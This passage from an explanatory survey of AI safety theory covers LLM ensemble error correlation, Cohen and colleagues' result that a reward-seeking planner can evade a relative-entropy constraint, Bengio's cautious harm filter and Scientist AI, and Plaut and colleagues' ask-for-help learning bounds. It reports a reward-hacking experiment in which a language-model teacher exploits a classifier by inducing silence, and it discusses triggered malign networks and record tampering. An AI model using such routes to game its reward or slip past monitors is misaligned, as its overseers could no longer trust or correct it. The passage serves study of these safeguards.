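The same happens with language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 of them on multiple-choice questions. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

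These figures favour Cohen's approach over voting. A system that asked a lawyer whenever any of the 15 models disagreed would give a wrong answer without asking on at most 1.6% of questions, compared with 15.7% for the majority vote. But 1.6% is far too many if a single error could be a catastrophe. The ideal learner can do better because one of its hypotheses is always right.

Using different random seeds may do little to make models' errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines language models that grade the answers of other models. Two graders built from the same base model, with different seeds in their final training, had an error correlation between 0.36 and 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second grader increased the effective number of independent graders by only 0.11. This is limited evidence against Kosoy's suggestion,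 because she proposed different starting points for the whole of training, while these graders inherited most of their parameters from the same base.

These errors are all accidental. A malign network that errs only on a chosen occasion would look like an honest one in every such test, and an ensemble would expose it only if another member predicted correctly on that occasion.

### Staying close to an imitator

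Developers already use a simpler safeguard when they train language models by reinforcement learning. They start with a base model trained to predict human text, then train it to give answers that earn reward, while limiting the new model's relative entropy from the base model. They hope that a model close to an imitator of people will not do anything people would never do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that this safeguard can fail even if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator.

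Part of the problem is that relative entropy depends on which policy comes first. Suppose the clerk never approves a certain kind of payment, and the imitator, which hasn't seen enough examples to be sure, approves it with probability 1%. The relative entropy of the clerk from the imitator is only about 0.01. A planner that matches the imitator exactly has zero relative entropy from the imitator but infinite relative entropy from the clerk, because it sometimes approves payments that the clerk never approves.

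The main theorem shows how a planner can exploit such leftover probability. For any event that has never happened, such as the bank changing its name, every hypothesis about the clerk has a counterpart. The counterpart makes the same predictions until the event, then predicts that the clerk will take whatever actions earn the most reward. If the extra clause takes 30 bits to write, the counterpart has about a billionth of the original's weight. No data from before the event can change that ratio.

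After the name change, the imitator gives the reward-seeking plan a probability of at least about one in a billion. The planner can therefore follow that plan with certainty and have a relative entropy from the imitator of at most 30 bits (about 21 nats). This is the total for the whole plan, so over a million actions the average is at most about 0.00002 nats per action. A developer who watches only that average would see almost nothing.

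Like malign hypotheses, these hypotheses predict correctly until a particular moment. But they don't need to contain agents, because the planner supplies the aim. They also don't need much weight, since the planner picks out the one it can use. The result is dangerous only if a plan that earns almost the maximum reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider this plausible for any system that could seize control of its own reward.

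More training data barely helps, because the theorem's limit depends on the amount of data only in that simple events gradually stop being new. The description length of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

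The experimenters looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy played the student. The teacher earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The experimenters capped the teacher's total relative entropy from the base model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Under a cap of 10 nats, the teacher can always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations.

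With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence, after which the base model predicted more silence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it did only part of this. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations, although the same budget had to cover more words.

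GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and preferred the base model's to the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 84.7%. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so they conclude that the teacher had moved further from human behaviour than from the base model.

The experiment supports the claim that a planner can switch an imitator to a simple pattern with little penalty, but it does not confirm every step of the theory. The pattern in the experiment was silence, which is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, whereas the theorem relies on reward-seeking being simple. The experiment also led to nothing worse than a bad conversation.

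Keeping the planner close to the conservative imitator instead would solve the problem in theory. If the clerk would never follow the reward-seeking plan and the true hypothesis is in the top set, the lowest probability that any hypothesis in that set gives the plan is zero, so the planner can't follow it under any finite budget. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the conservative imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues say an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant group of hypotheses.

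### A limit on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues apply the top set to a filter that checks another system's actions before they happen. They imagine a committee of experts whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that expert, so the safe course is to act on the committee's highest estimate of danger.

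In practice the hypotheses have different posterior weights, so the filter uses only those with the highest weights. Suppose three hypotheses assign the following risks to a transfer, and the filter blocks anything with a risk above 10%.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% |
| B | 0.3 | 5% |
| C | 0.1 | 40% |

The weighted average is 6.1%, so a filter that uses the average allows the transfer. With α = 0.2, the top set contains A and B, the highest estimate is 5%, and the filter still allows the transfer. With α = 0.05, the top set also includes C, and the filter blocks the transfer. If C is true, only the filter with α = 0.05 avoids a 40% risk of harm.

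The theorem states that if α is below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate in the top set is never lower than the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't use the top set. This bound is the largest product of a hypothesis's posterior weight and the probability of harm under that hypothesis, divided by δ × w. With δ = 1% and 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, dividing by δ × w means multiplying by 102,400, so the bound exceeds 100% unless the largest product is below about one in 100,000. The bound that uses the top set avoids this factor, but the top set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

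The approach can also protect the records that the filter learns from. One hypothesis might define harm by what actually happens, and another by what the records show. The two make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records. If α is small enough, both stay in the top set until then, so the filter can block the first attempt if the true hypothesis counts tampering as harmful.

Bengio and colleagues compared several filters in the game with explosions, over 10,000 rounds of up to 25 choices each. One filter, which used the true probabilities, prevented almost all explosions when the permitted risk per choice was low, but explosions were common when it was 10%. A 10% risk repeated 25 times leads to an explosion with probability 93%, so even perfect estimates do not make a system safe if the permitted risk is too high.

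A filter that used the posterior average also prevented explosions under a strict limit but often failed under a looser one. At intermediate values of α, the cautious filter performed about as well as the posterior-average filter.

The experiment had only 1,024 hypotheses, one of which was true, so the exact posterior weights could be calculated. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to estimate the weights with a neural network, how to correct for the network's errors, and how to stop the acting system from finding loopholes in the filter.

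### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has since made such a filter part of a larger research programme at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop AI that is safe by design. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and opportunities to act. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

The formal argument is in a paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced in July. The system would have three parts:

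1. A preparation stage turns raw text into statements about the world. It records most sources as claims, such as "a newspaper reported that the bank was solvent", and treats only things like direct measurements and proofs as facts.
2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior probability of any such statement.
3. Ordinary software decides what to do with the predictions. It withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of harm too far.

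The preparation stage is meant to stop the Predictor from adopting the goals of the people whose words it reads. Training must also ignore the consequences of predictions, so designers may not reward the Predictor or choose between versions of it based on what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues expect a system trained this way to be indifferent to those consequences.

Their safety theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It groups possible Predictors by their score on the training objective and uses the share of each group that is dangerous before training begins. Suppose that share is 2^-100. Even if training favoured dangerous Predictors by a factor of a billion, the probability of getting one would be only about 2^-70.

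This comes close to the theorem Christiano asked for, which would use the rarity of malign hypotheses instead of the prior weight of the true one. That rarity is an assumption, which Bengio and colleagues support by arguing that serious harm requires the Predictor to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many answers. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio described predictors with goals of their own as an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

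The size of that part depends on how the errors arise. If harm requires 1,000 particular errors, each with an independent probability of one half, all of them occur with probability 2^-1,000. But one internal feature might cause all 1,000, and if that feature arises with probability 2^-30, so does the harm. Bengio and colleagues answer that training would not directly favor such a feature. Christiano's argument about the universal prior describes how training could favor one indirectly. If the simplest good predictors are agents that predict well in order to gain influence, then training for accuracy alone could select them.

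The theorem also measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, not by what would really happen. If the data contain too little information about some danger, an honest Predictor may underestimate it. The theorem does not cover that case, nor does it cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of computing power or deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for the preparation stage but no algorithm.

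A Predictor without goals could still become part of a system that has them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the same kind of mathematics could be used to train an agent with similar guarantees. The 2026 paper's guarantees apply only to misalignment that arises within the Predictor, so the software around it would need its own safety argument.

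## Guarantees that rest on similarity between situations instead of a prior

The safety bounds in the dispute so far depend on how much prior weight a learner gives to the true hypothesis or to malign ones, and nobody knows those weights for a real system. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on prior weights. Their learner acts alone only when the current situation closely resembles one in which it has already seen what a person does. An earlier version appeared in 2024 as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help*.

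### A product of chances

At each of T steps, the learner sees an input, such as the details of a payment, and either acts or asks a mentor, such as a bank clerk. The payoff of each step is the chance that it causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of finishing all T steps without a catastrophe. If every payoff is 0.999, that chance is only 37% after 1,000 steps.

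The learner never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The learner gets information only by asking the mentor and seeing what the mentor does. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best one.

Regret here is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of a safe run minus the logarithm of the learner's. A regret of 0.1 means the learner's chance is about 90% of the mentor's. The number of questions must also grow more slowly than T, so that the learner gradually becomes self-sufficient.

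Ordinary online learning theory requires only that the average regret per step tend to zero, which is too weak to rule out catastrophe. Suppose the learner adds a risk of 1/√T to every step in a run of T steps. This meets the requirement, because the average shrinks as T grows. But in a run of a million steps, an added risk of 0.001 per step totals 1,000, so the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^-1000. Even an added risk of 1/T per step leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe, however long the run. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to tend to zero as T grows.

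A long run must then be safer in total than a short one, which is possible because the learner knows T in advance and is more careful in longer runs. Plaut and colleagues mention that restarting the learner with a horizon twice as long each time is a standard way to avoid fixing T. However, if the mentor is perfectly safe, later steps cannot cancel the regret from earlier ones, so restarting can keep the total regret small but cannot make it tend to zero.

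### Similar situations

The learner needs some way to draw conclusions about inputs it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference because it is usually intractable in complex environments. Instead they assume *local generalization*: for any two inputs x and x′, taking the mentor's action for x′ when the input is x lowers or raises the payoff by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

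compared with taking the mentor's action for x. The constant L limits how quickly the danger can change from one situation to the next.

For example, if a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a similar spot of 3.1 mm. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, copying the doctor's decision for the 3.1 mm spot adds at most one percentage point of risk.

Even with this assumption, no learner can succeed in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret is at least of order

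L × √(T/(Q + 1)),

where Q is the largest expected number of questions. This grows without limit. Even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, the learner's chance of avoiding one tends to zero in the worst case.

The proof uses a problem with many unrelated facts that the learner doesn't know. Suppose T is a trillion, L is 1, and the learner asks a million questions. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. This range is divided into a billion equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is right there. An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the learner has to guess in at least 99.9% of them and is wrong on about half of its steps.

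The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section, and its risk rises to one in two billion towards the middle. This rise is gradual enough to satisfy local generalization. A wrong action has an average risk of one in four billion, but half a trillion of them add up to a regret of 125, so the learner avoids catastrophe with a probability of about e^-125.

If there were only a million sections, the learner could ask once in each. If there were a trillion, wrong actions would do so little harm that the total regret would be only about 1/8. The problem is hard for the same reason as KWIK learning and Christiano's example of the eight transfers, which is that the learner learns so little from each answer.

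### Two measures of complexity

The positive theorem excludes such cases by assuming the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too rich. Learning theory has two standard measures of how rich a class is when its policies choose between two actions.

The VC dimension of a class of policies is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies can produce every combination of actions. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) defines it formally. One example is the class of policies that approve payments up to some limit and refuse larger ones. For any single payment, some of these policies approve it and others refuse it. But for two payments of different sizes, no policy refuses the smaller and approves the larger, so the VC dimension is 1.

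The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on any deterministic learner by choosing each input after seeing the learner's earlier answers. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes the adversary's strategy as a tree. Each branching point is an input, each branch is a possible right answer, and each path must fit at least one policy in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree. By the halving argument, it is at most log2(N) for a class of N policies.

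The Littlestone dimension is infinite for the payment limits. If amounts range from 0 to 1, the adversary first presents 0.5 and declares the learner's answer wrong. The limit must then lie in one half of the range, and the adversary presents the midpoint of that half. Since the range can be halved forever, the adversary can force an unlimited number of mistakes.

This strategy requires the adversary to choose exact amounts. With *smoothed* inputs, the adversary chooses only a probability distribution, and no region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under uniformly random inputs. If σ is 0.01, each input has at most a one in 10,000 chance of falling in a region that makes up a millionth of the range. Plaut and colleagues' theorem covers classes with a finite Littlestone dimension and, if the inputs are smoothed, classes with a finite VC dimension. Ordinary online learning is possible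 under the same conditions.

### Limiting both the number and the cost of mistakes

The algorithm first replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it. It gives them all equal weight and chooses a small number ε. With inputs of n dimensions, it then does the following at each step:

1. With probability 1/√(εT), it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that predicted a different action.
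2. Otherwise it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action this policy proposes.
3. It searches its record of questions for the most similar input where the mentor took that same action. If the distance is more than ε^(1/n), it asks the mentor and adds the answer to the record.
4. If the distance is smaller, it takes the proposed action.

The first two steps are a version of Hedge, a standard online learning method, and they limit the number of mistakes. The distance check limits how much risk each mistake adds. When the learner acts alone, the mentor has taken the same action in a situation at most ε^(1/n) away, so by local generalization the added risk is at most L × ε^(1/n). The total regret is at most the number of mistakes times this bound.

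A smaller ε makes mistakes rarer and less severe but requires more questions. With the value Plaut and colleagues choose, the regret is at most of order T^(-1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Regret | Questions | Increase in run length that cuts the regret limit tenfold | Run length at which the learner asks on a tenth of steps |
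|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(-1/5) | T^(9/10) | 100,000 times | 10^10 |
| 10 | T^(-1/21) | T^(41/42) | 10^21 times | 10^42 |
| 1,000 | T^(-1/2001) | T^(4001/4002) | 10^2001 times | 10^4002 |

These rates might be somewhat useful in two dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, about the number of pixels in a 32-by-32 greyscale image, a learner could ask at every step of any run that could ever take place and still stay within the limit on questions. The missing logarithm makes this worse, because T^(-1/2001) × log T keeps rising until T is about 10^869.

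The learner needs an example near every input it might meet. To have one in every cell with sides of 0.1, it needs 100 examples in a unit square, 10 billion in a ten-dimensional unit cube and 10^1000 in a thousand-dimensional one.

The constants matter even in two dimensions. Suppose the class has a VC dimension of 10, the inputs are uniformly random, L is 1 and the run lasts a million steps. The proof then allows roughly 2,400 mistakes, each adding a risk of up to 0.004. The bound on the total added risk is more than 9, so the theorem gives no assurance. The bound falls below 1% only when the run lasts about 2 × 10^23 steps.

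Simple one-dimensional problems are much easier. Plaut and colleagues describe another algorithm that divides the range of inputs into short intervals, asks once in each, and splits an interval in half after enough inputs have fallen into it. Suppose a perfectly safe clerk approves payments up to some limit, amounts range from 0 to 1, and L is 1. Over a million payments, the learner can keep its total chance of catastrophe below 0.4% while asking at most about 158,000 questions. Over a billion payments, the bound on that chance falls to about 0.013%, with at most about 28 million questions, or 2.8% of the payments. These bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the exact amounts, although the class of possible limits has an infinite Littlestone dimension.

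### Irreversible worlds and absent mentors

The first theorem is only about avoiding catastrophe and compares the learner with the mentor on the inputs the learner encounters. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues add a reward and let actions change which situations come next, sometimes permanently. They compare the learner's reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same start. If the learner enters a trap that the mentor would have avoided, it falls further behind at every later step.

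The proof uses the fact that the learner never sees the payoffs. The learner's behaviour therefore can't depend on them, so the first guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. This makes it possible to choose payoffs that treat reaching situations the mentor would have avoided as a catastrophe. If the total chance of reaching them is small, the learner earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The shortfall is at most T + 1 times the bound on regret in the catastrophe problem.

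Both the shortfall and the number of questions are at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again leaving out constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, this bound is 10% of the steps in two dimensions, 53% in ten and 99.3% in a thousand. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and its bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. They suggest starting with recorded examples so that the learner would not have to cover the whole space with questions.

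Unlike Kosoy's theorem about delegation, this one allows infinitely many states, so the learner may never see the same situation twice. But it guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can surpass its advisor.

A mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025; AISTATS 2026) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step the learner either abstains, for a reward of zero, or follows an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on one familiar input, and its reward changes gradually as inputs get farther from it.

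The learner tries the policy only within a certain distance of the familiar input, and stops using it in any region where its results are clearly bad. It therefore learns from mistakes that are harmful but not catastrophic. Liaw and Plaut show that the average regret tends to zero if the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. They also prove that no learner can achieve this if every input is extremely unfamiliar, because the learner then has no safe way to find out whether the policy works.

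### What takes the place of the prior weight

The distance check gives strong protection against malign policies. However much weight such a policy has, the learner follows it only when it proposes something the mentor did in a similar situation, so the theorem needs no estimate of the malign-to-true ratio. If the clerk has never sent money to the thief's account, the learner will ask before doing so. Even the network in Hubinger's example, which misbehaves once it sees the factors of RSA-2048, could choose only among actions the mentor took in similar situations, which local generalization makes nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice.

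Plaut and colleagues' limits also grow more slowly with the complexity of the policy class. A learner that must never make a mistake may need about a million questions for 2^20 equally weighted policies. Such a class has a Littlestone dimension of at most 20, and the limits grow only in proportion to the dimension d of the class. Local generalization makes this possible because it turns most mistakes into small added risks.

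However, these guarantees can still depend on description length, because the class of all policies up to K bits long can have a Littlestone dimension d of about K. If describing a person takes 10^14 bits, as Christiano suggested, d could be that large. Even in two dimensions, d × T^(-1/5) would then stay above 1 until T reached 10^70.

The theorem still needs a form of realizability, since the mentor's policy must belong to the class. The algorithm is also no easier to run than Bayesian inference. In the two-dimensional example with a VC dimension of 10, the upper bound on the length of its list is about 10^64 policies, and the learner has to update them one by one.

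### A mentor with one rare exception

Suppose the clerk approves every payment except those to one particular account, and a single payment to that account would ruin the bank. The class of such policies, one for each possible account, has a Littlestone dimension of only 1, because a learner that approves everything until it is corrected, then rejects payments to that account, makes at most one mistake. A learnable class therefore does not protect against a rare exception, and any protection has to come from local generalization.

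For a payment to the dangerous account, refusing is safe and approving is fatal, so the payoffs differ by 1. Local generalization then requires every payment the clerk approves to be at least 1/L away from this one. If the nearest approved payment is 0.001 away, L must be at least 1,000. The theorem still applies, but its limit on regret is 1,000 times higher than when L is 1. To make up for that, the run would have to be 10^15 times longer in two dimensions and 10^63 times longer in ten.

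If there is no gap at all, the assumption fails for every value of L. Plaut and colleagues construct such a case, in which the mentor acts differently in one hidden interval of inputs and any departure from the mentor's action is fatal. With a trillion steps, a million questions and a billion possible intervals, the learner has at most a 0.1% chance of finding the hidden one, but about 1,000 inputs fall inside it. They prove that as T grows, any learner that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the VC dimension is only 2 and the inputs are uniformly random.

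Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case in which the risk from a spot on an X-ray jumps at 3 mm. They argue that a better encoding would treat spots just below and just above that size as very different. The learner needs to know only the distances between inputs, not the encoding. But those distances must set the dangerous case apart before the learner has met it, so whoever designs the measure has to anticipate what kinds of difference could be fatal. Engineers have methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but Plaut and colleagues say it is an open question whether the distances these methods measure satisfy local generalization.
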